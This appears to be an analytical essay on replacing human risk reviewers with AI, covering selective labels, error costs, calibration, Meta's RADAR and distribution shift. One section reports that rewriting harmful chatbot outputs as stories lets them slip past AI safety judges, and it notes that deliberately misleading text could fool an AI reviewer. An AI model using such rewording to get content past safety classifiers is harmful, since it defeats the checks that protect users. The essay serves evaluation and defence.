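Suppose 50 of a company's proposals are dangerous. Reviewers block 40 and approve 10, which go on to cause harm. The company then tries an AI on every proposal the reviewers approved, and it flags 5 of the 10 harmful ones. The AI would be useful as a second reader, but it hasn't been tested on the 40 dangerous proposals the reviewers blocked. If it would have approved all of those, a company that replaced its reviewers with it would miss 45 dangers instead of 10.

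The company could fill the gap by assuming that every blocked proposal was dangerous, but then it would be relying on the reviewers' verdict again. If it assumed they were all harmless, it would count every correct block as a false alarm.

### What the bail study could and couldn't recover

Bail decisions have the same problem, and there are enough of them to study it. American judges decide whether defendants wait for trial in jail or at home, based largely on what they expect each defendant to do if released. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) compared judges' decisions with an algorithm's predictions. The data showed whether released defendants committed crimes, but not what jailed defendants would have done.

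One workaround is to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones of the same age, with the same charge and criminal record. But a judge may have seen something that isn't in the data, such as a threat in the courtroom. The jailed defendants would then be more dangerous than the released ones they were matched to, and an algorithm that released them would seem safer than it is.

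Kleinberg and colleagues found a partial remedy in the fact that some judges are stricter than others. Because courts assigned cases to judges almost at random, lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. This allows a comparison in three steps:

1. Take the defendants whom a lenient judge released, since their outcomes are known.
2. Have the algorithm choose the riskiest of them to jail, until it and the lenient judge together have jailed as large a share as a stricter judge did.
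3. Compare the crime rate among the defendants who are still free with the rate among those the stricter judge released.

Suppose each judge sees 1,000 defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 180 commit crimes. The stricter judge releases 800, of whom 152 do. If the algorithm picks 100 of the lenient judge's 900 to jail, and 50 of them would have committed crimes, then 130 of the remaining 800 commit crimes. As many people are jailed as under the stricter judge, but there are 22 fewer crimes. This suggests that the algorithm chose better than the stricter judge, although the difference could be luck in a sample this small.

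In one simulation, Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that the algorithm could reduce crime by up to about a quarter without jailing more people, or reduce the number of people in jail by up to about 42% without increasing crime. These estimates are less certain than the comparison between judges because they also depend on assumptions about jailed defendants. When the researchers had the algorithm predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour, the results suggested that judges treat "noise" as signal. This fits Goldberg's finding that people lose accuracy by reacting to things that don't matter.

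The comparison between judges works only for defendants whom at least one judge would release. It can show whether an algorithm is good at choosing whom else to jail, but not whether it could safely release people whom every judge jails. Judges may also care about things the algorithm doesn't predict, such as whether a crime is violent or whether decisions are racially fair. The recorded outcome is also imperfect, since the police don't catch everyone who commits a crime.

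A company could try the same method by assigning proposals at random to stricter and more lenient reviewers, then recording which approved features caused harm. It would need a great many proposals. Courts handle millions of bail decisions, and a new arrest can be traced to the recorded decision to release that person. A company with 100 serious risks a year might trace only a handful of harms to particular approvals, too few to tell whether a reviewer with fewer harms had better judgement or better luck.

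*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes using the experts' verdict as the standard for cases they consistently reject. This is often sensible. If every reviewer would block a feature that publishes children's home addresses, nobody needs to launch it to find out whether they are right. But reviewers can also be consistently too cautious, or block a whole class of harmless features because of one old scandal. Because blocked features never launch, no outcome will reveal these mistakes, so the best standard a company has for such features is a panel that hears the argument for approving them.

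## Missed risks, false alarms and which cases to hand over

The fourth premise is that the AI's errors do no more harm than the reviewers'. Even a company with a sound reference standard can't check this just by counting errors, because clearing a dangerous feature usually does much more harm than blocking a harmless one.

### How many false alarms a missed risk is worth

Suppose a company handles 10,000 reviews a year, of which 100 are high-risk. Its reviewers have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. The AI has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 97%.

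| | Missed risks | False alarms | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 20 | 990 | 1,010 |
| AI | 30 | 297 | 327 |

The AI makes about two-thirds fewer errors, but it misses half as many serious risks again. If a missed risk costs M and a false alarm costs F, the AI is the better choice only if

30M + 297F < 20M + 990F

which simplifies to 10M < 693F, or M < 69.3F. A missed risk therefore has to cost less than about 69 false alarms. If a false alarm costs the company $1,000 in delay and rework, the limit is about $69,000. An awkwardly worded privacy notice probably costs less than that, but a feature that leads a stalker to someone's door costs far more.

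The limit depends on how common high-risk cases are as well as on the AI. It equals the number of harmless cases per high-risk case, multiplied by the AI's gain in specificity and divided by its loss in sensitivity, here 99 × 0.07 / 0.10, or about 69. If 5% of cases were high-risk, the limit would fall to about 13 false alarms. The same AI could therefore suit a team that rarely builds anything dangerous but be a bad choice for a team that works on children's accounts.

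This calculation treats all missed risks as equally bad. Suppose that missing an ordinary risk is as bad as 20 false alarms, but that one of the 100 risks could get someone killed, and missing it is as bad as 5,000. If the AI and the reviewers miss only ordinary risks, the AI's errors are as bad as 897 false alarms and the reviewers' are as bad as 1,390. If the deadly risk is among the 30 that the AI misses, the AI's total rises to 5,877. The AI misses 30 risks in both cases, so a company also needs to look at which ones it missed.

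### Moving the threshold

Many AI reviewers give each case a score, and the company decides how high the score must be before the AI flags the case. Lowering this threshold catches more risks but raises more false alarms. The AI in the example might perform like this:

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed risks | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 97% | 30 | 297 |
| Medium | 80% | 94% | 20 | 594 |
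| Low | 90% | 85% | 10 | 1,485 |

At the medium threshold, the AI misses as many risks as the reviewers and raises 396 fewer false alarms, so it is better no matter how serious a missed risk is. At the low threshold, it misses 10 fewer risks than the reviewers but raises 495 more false alarms, so it is better only if a missed risk is more than about 50 times as bad as a false alarm. A company that tested only the high threshold might reject an AI that would do better than its reviewers at a lower one.

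The company can choose a threshold by the same arithmetic. Lowering it from high to medium avoids 10 missed risks but adds 297 false alarms, which is worthwhile if one missed risk is worse than about 30 false alarms. Lowering it from medium to low avoids another 10 missed risks but adds 891 more false alarms, which is worthwhile only if one missed risk is worse than about 89 false alarms. Another AI might do worse than the reviewers at every threshold, in which case changing the threshold would not help.

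Amazon's streaming service, Prime Video, freezes all changes to its software during live events, although only about 5% of changes cause incidents. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) describes a classifier that could let the safer changes through. On past data from 2024, it caught 78.8% of the risky changes, and 92.6% of the changes it flagged were risky. These figures imply that it missed more than three risky changes for every false alarm. That balance is odd for a system meant to prevent incidents, since a flag only sends a change to a person. The paper points out that a lower threshold would catch more. As tested, the classifier would have let through about a fifth of the risky changes, all of which a complete freeze would have blocked, so these results don't support the paper's suggestion that it could reduce the freeze without compromising safety.

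### Clearing the easy cases

A company can let the AI decide the easy cases and hand the rest to reviewers, which researchers call classification with a reject option. Chow worked out the best rule in 1970, and *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains it for two classes. If a missed risk and a false alarm are equally bad, and handing over a case is a fifth as bad as either, the AI should clear a case when the chance that it is high-risk is below 20%, flag it when the chance is above 80%, and hand over everything in between.

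That version assumes that missed risks and false alarms cost the same. Suppose instead that a missed risk costs 100 times as much as a false alarm, and a human review costs half as much as a false alarm. If p is the chance that a case is high-risk, the expected costs are:

- 100p for clearing it
- 1 − p for blocking it
- 0.5 for escalating it to a reviewer who always gets it right

The AI should clear the case only if p is below 0.5%, or 1 in 200, and block it only if p is above 50%. With the fallible reviewers from the first example, escalating no longer guarantees the right verdict, so the AI could clear cases with p up to about 0.75%. If 1% of all cases are high-risk, even this higher limit requires the AI to recognise cases that are clearly safer than average. Being 95% sure that a case is safe still leaves p at 5%, far above the limit.

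A company can plot the error rate on the cases the AI decides against the share of cases it decides, known as coverage. Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, published figures from which one can draw a curve of this kind. They trained language models at Meta on past code changes to predict which would cause a serious fault for users, then tested them on 181,052 later changes, of which 305 had caused one. For the best model, the results imply:

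| Share of changes cleared, safest first | Serious faults among them | Faults per 100,000 cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35 | 39 |
| 90% | 176 | 108 |
| 95% | 225 | 131 |
| 100% | 305 | 168 |

Holding back the riskiest 5% of changes would catch one fault for every 113 changes held back. The next 5% would catch one per 184, and the next 40% one per 514. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) notes the same pattern in Chow's work, where the first cases handed over reduce errors the most and later ones reduce them less and less. To decide where to stop, the company has to put a price on a fault. If a fault costs as much as 300 reviews, the company should hold back the first 10% of changes but not all of the next 40%.

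The costs assigned to errors and human reviews can decide the result of a test. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict when a language model's content moderation verdict was wrong, so that a person could check it. They estimated the cost of a wrong verdict from the customers a business would lose, and set the cost of a human review at about 64% of that. Under this estimate, harm to users counts only if it drives customers away, and leaving up a threat costs the same as wrongly removing a joke. Bachar and colleagues acknowledge that real costs vary with severity.

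They report that their method cut costs by up to 71% compared with simpler ways of choosing which cases to escalate, but the savings are unreliable because their formula double-counts the benefit of catching an error. If a wrong verdict costs 1 and a review costs 0.64, catching the error saves 0.36. The formula assigns 1 to an error that gets through and −0.36 to one that a reviewer catches, a difference of 1.36. Their evidence that the small model can spot likely errors doesn't depend on the formula. For text, the small model scored a correct verdict higher than a wrong one 86% to 93% of the time, depending on the language model. For videos, it did so 66% to 89% of the time.

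### Whether confidence tracks correctness

Chow's rule works only if the AI's scores reflect its real chance of error. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that the rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), earlier researchers found that the rule performs poorly when the probability estimates are far off.

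The easiest score to get from a language model is the confidence it gives when prompted. Confidence is calibrated if, for example, 90% of the verdicts given with 90% confidence are right. A company can often fix poor calibration. If verdicts given with 98% confidence are right 82% of the time, the company can treat 98% as 82%. But if the model gives 98% for almost everything, the company still can't tell which verdicts to check.

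Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 14 models pick the correct answer from each pair and give a confidence score. They grouped the verdicts by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. The gap was 12 percentage points for the best-calibrated model, Qwen3-235B, and 39 for GPT-4o, which was right only half the time. Most models were overconfident in the verdicts they scored as nearly certain, which are the ones a company would want to accept without human review.

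Some newer models are much better calibrated, but this depends on the task. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence exceeded its accuracy by only 0.1 points. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), the same model answered questions from evidence and gave almost all its answers a confidence above 90%. Its confidence in those answers was about 98%, but only about 82% of them were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested a version of GPT-5.6 Sol on 100 unsolved geometry problems. It estimated its chance of success at 62% on average but solved only 10% of the problems, although it tended to give higher chances to the ones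 it solved.

A company therefore can't assume that a model calibrated on one task will be calibrated on risk review, or that the latest model will be well calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that larger models and more reasoning generally improved calibration, but that one of Google's newest models was the worst calibrated in the study.

Stated confidence may also reflect how committed a model is to its answer more than whether the answer is right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked models questions and how confident they were in their answers, then let them keep or withdraw each answer. Their confidence predicted whether they would keep an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right. In four models that answered without extended reasoning, a right answer got a higher stated confidence than a wrong one only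 51% to 68% of the time, where 50% is chance. The probabilities that the models assigned to the answer options did better, at 62% to 80%. A company that can get those probabilities should probably use them, but many commercial models don't provide them.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) tested whether models decline to answer more often when they are told that the penalty for a wrong answer is larger. They did not, even though their stated confidence was often informative enough to show when they should. Declining to answer is similar to escalating a case, so this suggests that the company should collect the score and apply the threshold itself, rather than tell the model how bad a missed risk would be and let it decide when to escalate.

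A company should also choose the confidence threshold using past cases with known verdicts. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) tested keeping only the verdicts where GPT-4's confidence was above 85%, with the aim of 85% agreement with people. On some datasets, agreement often fell below that target.

Even a well-chosen threshold can fail when the model misses a risk entirely. If its assessment of Run Together leaves out stalking, it may rate the feature safe with high confidence, and that score won't send the feature to a human reviewer. The model will mostly escalate cases where it identifies a danger but has low confidence in how much weight to give it.

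### Automating only the low-risk decisions

Meta defends its product risk review by saying that it automates only low-risk decisions. This can be circular, because classifying a case as low-risk is itself a risk judgement. It isn't circular if the cases can be sorted without judging risk. For example, a company can check that a change only corrects the spelling of a help page, and a rule that approves such changes automatically is easy to apply and hard to get badly wrong. But if the rule is that "minor updates to existing social features" are low-risk, someone has to think about what strangers could do with Run Together to decide whether it is minor, and that is the judgement the company said it was leaving to people.

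The company should therefore measure how many high-risk cases end up in the low-risk group. Suppose an AI puts 9,000 of the 10,000 cases in that group, including 10 of the 100 high-risk ones, and clears them all. The group looks very safe, because only 1 in 900 of its cases is high-risk. Reviewers get the other 1,000 cases, 90 of which are high-risk. If they still catch 80% of those, they miss 18, and the company misses 28 in total, compared with 20 if reviewers had seen every case.

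But the company has saved 9,000 reviews, so its reviewers could spend more time on the cases they still see. If that raised their sensitivity above about 89%, the company would miss fewer risks than before. The extra harm would also be smaller if the AI mainly cleared cases that reviewers would have missed anyway. Partial delegation can therefore make people safer, but only if the company uses some of the saved time to review the hard cases better. If it cuts reviewers in proportion to the cases, it will probably miss more risks than before.

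### RADAR, Meta's automated code review

Meta has published more detail about how it automates part of its code review, which is separate from its product risk review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that approves some software changes without a human reviewer. Meta built it because AI tools had greatly increased the amount of code its engineers produce, and reviewers were falling behind.

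A change goes through several stages:

1. RADAR identifies whether a person or an automated tool wrote the change. Some tools make the same mechanical edit every time, and once staff have approved such a tool, its changes skip the later AI checks.
2. It excludes certain changes, such as those to open-source code or code covered by financial-reporting rules. Meta's AI coding tool works from prepared instructions, and a set of instructions qualifies only if its changes have caused no incidents in the past 60 days and engineers have rarely undone them.
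3. A model called the Diff Risk Score, which grew out of the work by Abreu and colleagues, ranks the change by how likely it is to cause an incident. By default, a change written by a person must be among the safest 5%. For automated changes, the limit is usually the safest 20% or 50%.
4. A language model reads the code. It must be at least 8 out of 10 confident and place every edit in a safe category, such as formatting or removing unused code. Any sign of risk sends the change to a person.
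5. If an automated change passes, RADAR waits before adding it to Meta's code so that a person can still reject it. For a change written by a person, RADAR decides whether someone must review it afterwards or whether nobody needs to.

RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and added 331,720 of them to Meta's code. Compared with other changes, those RADAR reviewed were undone at one third the rate and caused production incidents (faults in the running service) at one fiftieth the rate.

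Meta had selected the changes RADAR reviewed for being safe, so these figures compare easy changes with hard ones and don't show that RADAR reviews code better than people do. A change that corrects a comment, for example, will rarely cause an incident, whoever reviews it. Adams and colleagues make the same point when they write that eligibility "itself encodes the risk management strategy".

In the earlier experiment by Abreu and colleagues, the half of the changes that their best model ranked as riskier caused faults at nearly eight times the rate of the safer half, which gives an idea of how much selection matters. RADAR uses a similar score, often with a stricter limit, and adds several other filters. It is impossible to say how much, if any, of the fiftyfold difference would remain after accounting for selection.

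Adams and colleagues did not control for selection in the safety figures. They compared the raw rates using Fisher's exact test, which shows that the differences are very unlikely to be due to chance but does not identify their cause. They used a stronger method for speed, comparing how review times shifted as RADAR covered more changes. They acknowledge that Meta did not assign changes to RADAR at random and that hidden differences could affect the results.

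The published rates may also be too low for the changes RADAR itself added to the code, because they are calculated over all the changes it reviewed, including more than 200,000 that it did not add. If all the incidents came from the changes it did add, the incident rate for those would be about 1.6 times the published rate, but still far below the rate for other changes.

After Meta loosened the Diff Risk Score limit from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, RADAR's approval rate reached about 60%. Adams and colleagues conclude that this did not make the code less safe. They may be right, but the published figures don't support the conclusion, because they include no incident or revert rate from before the limit was loosened to compare with the rate after. The overall rates cover all 535,290 changes, so a rise in incidents among the newly eligible ones might not show up in them.

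The best evidence in RADAR's favour is in a footnote, which reports that experts examined all the incidents and apparently judged that a human reviewer would not have detected any of them. But Adams and colleagues don't give the number of incidents or describe how the experts reached that view, and the experts already knew what had gone wrong.

Counting incidents would also work less well for product risk review. If a change exposes where people go running, the service keeps working and there may be no incident to count.

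### What random assignment would add

Meta could test whether skipping human review makes eligible changes less safe by taking changes that had passed every stage, letting RADAR add a random half to the code, and sending the other half to reviewers. Both groups would have about the same mix of easy and hard changes, so a difference in incidents too large to be chance would come from the review. To test the looser limit, Meta could repeat the experiment on changes ranked between the safest 25% and the safest 50%.

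Such an experiment would need many changes because incidents are rare. If eligible changes caused 39 incidents per 100,000, like the safer half in the test by Abreu and colleagues, Meta would need about 60,000 changes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. RADAR has reviewed up to 25,000 changes a day, so this might take only a couple of weeks. But people would have to review 60,000 changes that RADAR would otherwise have handled. If the true rate is about 3.4 per 100,000 (one fiftieth of about 170), Meta would need roughly 700,000 changes in each group. It might then have to count more common problems instead, such as changes that engineers have to undo.

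Meta already runs such experiments in the same review system. In *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues randomly assigned 15,794 of the riskiest changes either to the usual review or to one with an additional recommended reviewer. With the additional reviewer, code authors abandoned 13% more changes, and about 10% more changes fell below the high-risk threshold. The experiment did not measure whether fewer incidents followed. A lower risk score is a weak substitute for counting incidents, because code authors could see the score and knew that lowering it would remove the warning.

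## What happens when the cases change

The fifth premise is that an AI reviewer will do as well on future cases as it did in testing. A company can only test on cases it already has, and next year's products will differ from last year's. Researchers call a difference between the test cases and the cases a system now receives "distribution shift."

### How a test result goes out of date

Suppose the company behind the running app tests an AI reviewer on last year's proposals, and it does well. Three kinds of shift could make that result misleading:

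- The inputs can change. The company starts making smart glasses, opens an office that writes its proposals in Portuguese, or lets teams draft proposals with a chatbot.
- The base rate can change. The company starts selling to schools, and serious risks rise from 1 proposal in 100 to 5 in 100.
- The right answer can change. A new law bans apps from showing strangers where children exercise, or police discover that burglars use running routes to work out when people are out. The company should now block a feature that it was right to approve last year.

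The figures a company quotes can also be out of date when the cases haven't changed, if it has replaced the model or rewritten the prompt since the test.

If the base rate of high-risk proposals rises, the AI will miss more of them even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Suppose an AI with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% reviews 10,000 proposals. If 1% are high-risk, it misses 20 of them, and about 1 in 471 of the proposals it clears is high-risk. If 5% are high-risk, it misses 100, or about 1 in 91 of those it clears. In practice, a change in the base rate often comes with other shifts. Selling to schools, for example, also brings unfamiliar features and different laws.

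### A sepsis model in other hospitals

Some of the best measurements come from hospitals. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American company that sells medical records software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who doesn't, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

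Researchers in Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019 and found an AUC of only 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. At the alert threshold they used, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). It still raised an alert in 18% of all stays, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

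Part of that gap comes from how the two tests defined and timed sepsis, not from moving the model to a new hospital. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated it to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and removed alerts that came after a clinician had already acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition.

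The choice of definition may have hidden a serious weakness. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes later research in which the model did no better than a coin toss on data from before patients received tests or treatment. It had apparently been relying on signs that doctors were already worried. An AI reviewer could fail in the same way. If old files contain the questions that a suspicious reviewer sent to the product team, the AI may do well on those files but much worse on a proposal nobody has read yet.

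Other hospitals had similar trouble with the model. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies and got an AUC of 0.65, with large differences between hospitals. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

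### Retraining the model for each hospital

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it at four American health systems that had done so:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
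| Score at which an alert catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients without sepsis who trigger an alert | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |

This time the results were close to the developer's figures of 0.83 to 0.86. The second version scored higher than the first at every site; the first scored between 0.65 and 0.84. The alerts may have raised the second version's scores a little by prompting doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that counted towards the definition of sepsis, but sepsis rates did not change after the hospitals switched. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

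Even so, the four health systems could not have shared a threshold. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, possibly far fewer. A company that sets its AI reviewer's threshold on one team's proposals and then applies it to another team's could make the same mistake.

It is less clear how much the local retraining helped. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version without local retraining at three Massachusetts hospitals and found an AUC of 0.86, within the range of the retrained models. That figure uses the highest score from each hospital stay. Judging every prediction separately gave an AUC of 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one. The retrained models had AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 on separate predictions, but the two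 studies calculated these figures differently.

A model's measured performance can also change when the definition of a correct answer changes, even if the patients and the model stay the same. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026), researchers in Boston scored one set of predictions against three established definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 depending on the definition, and the number of patients counted as having sepsis ranged from 2,366 to 5,832.

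The mix of patients mattered more. Under the definition of sepsis the model had learned from, the AUC was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department. Most of the others went home the same day, and few of them had sepsis, so they were easy to tell apart from the patients who did. An AI reviewer's score will be inflated in the same way if most of the test cases are obviously low-risk changes, such as new button colours.

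Dutta and colleagues detected no decline in performance over almost six months. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* found a decline over a longer period in a different sepsis model, which was trained on data from intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010. Among 100 patients from 2017 to 2019, of whom 11 had sepsis, that model would miss about one more case and raise seven more false alarms than it would have in 2008 to 2010.

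Change can also come within weeks. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the first version's alerts before and after COVID-19 arrived. The share of patients triggering an alert each day rose from 9% three weeks before a hospital system's first case to 21% three weeks after. Nurses in Michigan complained, and their hospital paused the alerts. The researchers did not measure accuracy, and the alerts may still have been accurate, because hospitals had cancelled routine surgery and the remaining patients were sicker.

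### The same content in another style or language

A shift doesn't have to involve new content. In 2025 Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, took 100 chatbot outputs, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite them as bullet points, as news and as a story. People who labelled the new versions without seeing the original labels agreed with them at least 99% of the time. Four AI judges built for safety missed the following numbers of the 50 harmful outputs:

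| Judge | Original | Bullet points | News | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 6 | 7 | 12 | 18 |
| ShieldGemma | 25 | 24 | 26 | 35 |
| WildGuard | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Rewriting outputs as stories tripled the number of harmful outputs that HarmBench missed. WildGuard's misses rose from one to six, but its accuracy fell only from 93% to 91% because it also raised fewer false alarms.

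The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because there were only 50 harmful outputs, and larger or newer models may be less sensitive to style. But the results give a company good reason to test its own AI reviewer on proposals written in several styles. For example, a team might pitch Run Together with a story about Anna, who moves to a new city and makes friends on her morning run. The feature would be just as dangerous as when described in a list of technical specifications. Text written deliberately to mislead an AI reviewer can make it miss many more risks than an innocent change of style can.

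Changing the language can have a larger effect. *Lost in Localization* (2025) tested 13 safety systems on text in Singlish (the English-based everyday language of Singapore), Chinese, Malay and Tamil. WildGuard, which had an average F1 of 86% on standard English benchmarks, scored 47% on the new benchmark. The benchmarks contain different texts, so harder cases may explain part of that drop. Stronger evidence comes from comparing languages within the new benchmark, where Amazon's system scored 67% on Singlish, 18% on Malay and less than 1% on both Chinese and Tamil.

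The best systems, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard, averaged about 82%, so the drop isn't inevitable. But a high score in English doesn't guarantee a high score in other languages. In *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, gpt-oss-safeguard scored 97% in English, and every family of models did best in English.

In an unfamiliar language, a classifier may raise more false alarms rather than miss more risks. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports that HaloGuard, another safety classifier, raised many more false alarms in South and Southeast Asian languages but still missed little harmful content. Users of those languages would have more of their harmless posts blocked. Either kind of error can lower a single score such as F1, so a company entering a new market has to measure missed risks and false alarms separately.

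### Privacy policies after a new law

Privacy is one area where the right answer can change. In 2016, researchers published OPP-115, a collection of 115 website privacy policies whose passages people had sorted by topic, such as data retention or sharing with other companies. *Privacy Policies Across the Ages* (2022) used OPP-115 to train classifiers for policies from 1996 to 2021, but warned that new regulations might have introduced terms the classifiers had never seen.

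One such regulation, a 2018 California law, requires businesses to disclose whether they sell personal information. *Privacy Washing* (2026) explains that OPP-115 has no separate category for selling data, so statements about sales fall under sharing with third parties.

*Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier* (2026) shows that a classifier can fail when its categories no longer fit the documents it sorts. PrivBERT, a language model specialised in privacy policies, sorted passages from the OPP-115 corpus with 74% accuracy. On current policies, it agreed with the paper's own classifications only 5.1% of the time, with a kappa of −0.04, slightly below the agreement expected by chance.

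The paper attributes this collapse to the passage of time, but the categories had changed too. For example, labelling a statement about selling data as third-party sharing is correct under the 2016 scheme but counts as an error under the new one. PrivBERT also had no training examples for the newer categories on automated decisions and sensitive data. After the researchers retrained it on newer policies, its accuracy was 82%. The classifications it had to match are imperfect too. Even on passages where all three of OPP-115's human annotators agreed, the paper's method matched their labels 81% of the time.

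The cause makes little difference to a company that relies on the old classifier. If a reviewer needs to know which business partners sell data, she can't find out from a classifier that lacks that category, however accurate it is on the categories it has.

### Giving a language model the new rule

Language models seem easier to adapt when rules change, because a company can describe the new rule in the prompt instead of collecting examples and retraining. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) makes this argument for content moderation. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) gives the example of telling Meta's Llama Guard to ban all mention of cryptocurrencies.

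In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested whether 13 AI judges, including three built specifically for safety, follow a safety policy when it changes. They first gave the judges an ordinary policy, then two altered ones. One altered policy classified any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. The other classified even neutral information about a sensitive topic, such as a question about where to find help with self-harm, as unsafe.

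On 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts on average, when the new rules required them to change more than 15%. They were up to 15 percentage points less accurate by the new rules than by the ordinary policy. Measured against the ordinary policy, they were just as accurate when the researchers left it out of the prompt. This suggests that the judges were mostly applying what they had learned in training, which happened to match the ordinary policy. A company that tested them only on that policy would wrongly conclude that they were following its instructions.

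When the researchers gave the judges a new rule that only ball sports were unsafe, most judges got every sports-related case right. But some, including the Claude models, got 15% to 45% of cases wrong when the text was harmful in the ordinary sense but had nothing to do with sport. Llama Guard also did badly.

The researchers then kept the altered policies but replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2" and removed every mention of safety. The judges changed their verdicts more than twice as often as before, though still less often than they should have. They could evidently interpret the new rules but had trouble applying them when they conflicted with their training.

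This is strong evidence that a company can't just add a rule and assume its AI reviewer will follow it. It is weaker evidence about product privacy, because developers train their models heavily on topics such as self-harm and probably less on whether an app should show running routes. A model with less training on a topic might follow a new rule about it more readily.

New facts were easier to convey than new rules. Alloula and colleagues also gave the judges 194 English prompts containing slang or events from after July 2024. A short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised F1 by 0.06 on average, and irrelevant explanations did no noticeable harm. With the right explanation, some weaker models did about as well as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The benefit varied, and one model did slightly worse. Someone also has to notice that a term needs explaining. If burglars have only just begun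 to use running routes, the person who maintains the prompt may not know about it yet.

### Replacing the model or the prompt

Every new rule in the prompt also changes the system that the company tested. The study of car hazards showed that even asking models to write out their reasoning can make them miss many more risks.

Replacing the model can matter as much. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 applied the same rule about chatbot replies very differently, so a company that switched from one to the other would get much stricter or much more lenient reviews, and its old test results would not apply to the new model.

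Companies can't always choose when this happens. Perspective API, a widely used tool for scoring abusive comments, is being retired as platforms move to language models, according to *Policy Over Purpose* (2026). The replacement may well be better, since Perspective's F1 was only 28% in the Singapore benchmark. But even a better model needs its own test and threshold, as with the two versions of the sepsis model.

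### General models and narrow classifiers

The case for general models on unfamiliar material is strongest when nobody has labelled any of it. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026) tested OpenAI's personal-data detector, which was built from a language model, on made-up medical records without extra training. It had an F1 of 0.46, compared with 0.27 for Presidio, Microsoft's detector, and 0.11 for a smaller model trained to recognise names and places.

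The smaller model overtook OpenAI's after training on about 1,000 labelled medical examples. On ordinary English text, it needed about 500. A general model may therefore be better for the first months of a new kind of case, and a specialised one after that. However, OpenAI's detector did poorly on Arabic and Cyrillic text, with F1 scores of 0.04 and 0.03.

Specialised training is a handicap mainly when it is narrow. Training on related tasks can help a model with a new task even before examples of that task exist. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) compared a language model trained on many hate-speech datasets with the same model given only a prompt. The trained model generally did better, including on datasets left out of its training.

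Both language models and other systems can perform worse when the cases change. *Mind the Gap* (Zafar and Nowaczyk, 2026) tested three detectors of personal data on seven kinds of realistic change in the input. The detectors were a conventional classifier, a largely rule-based system and a small language model. All three got significantly worse, but they failed in different ways, so a company could use more than one to catch what another misses.

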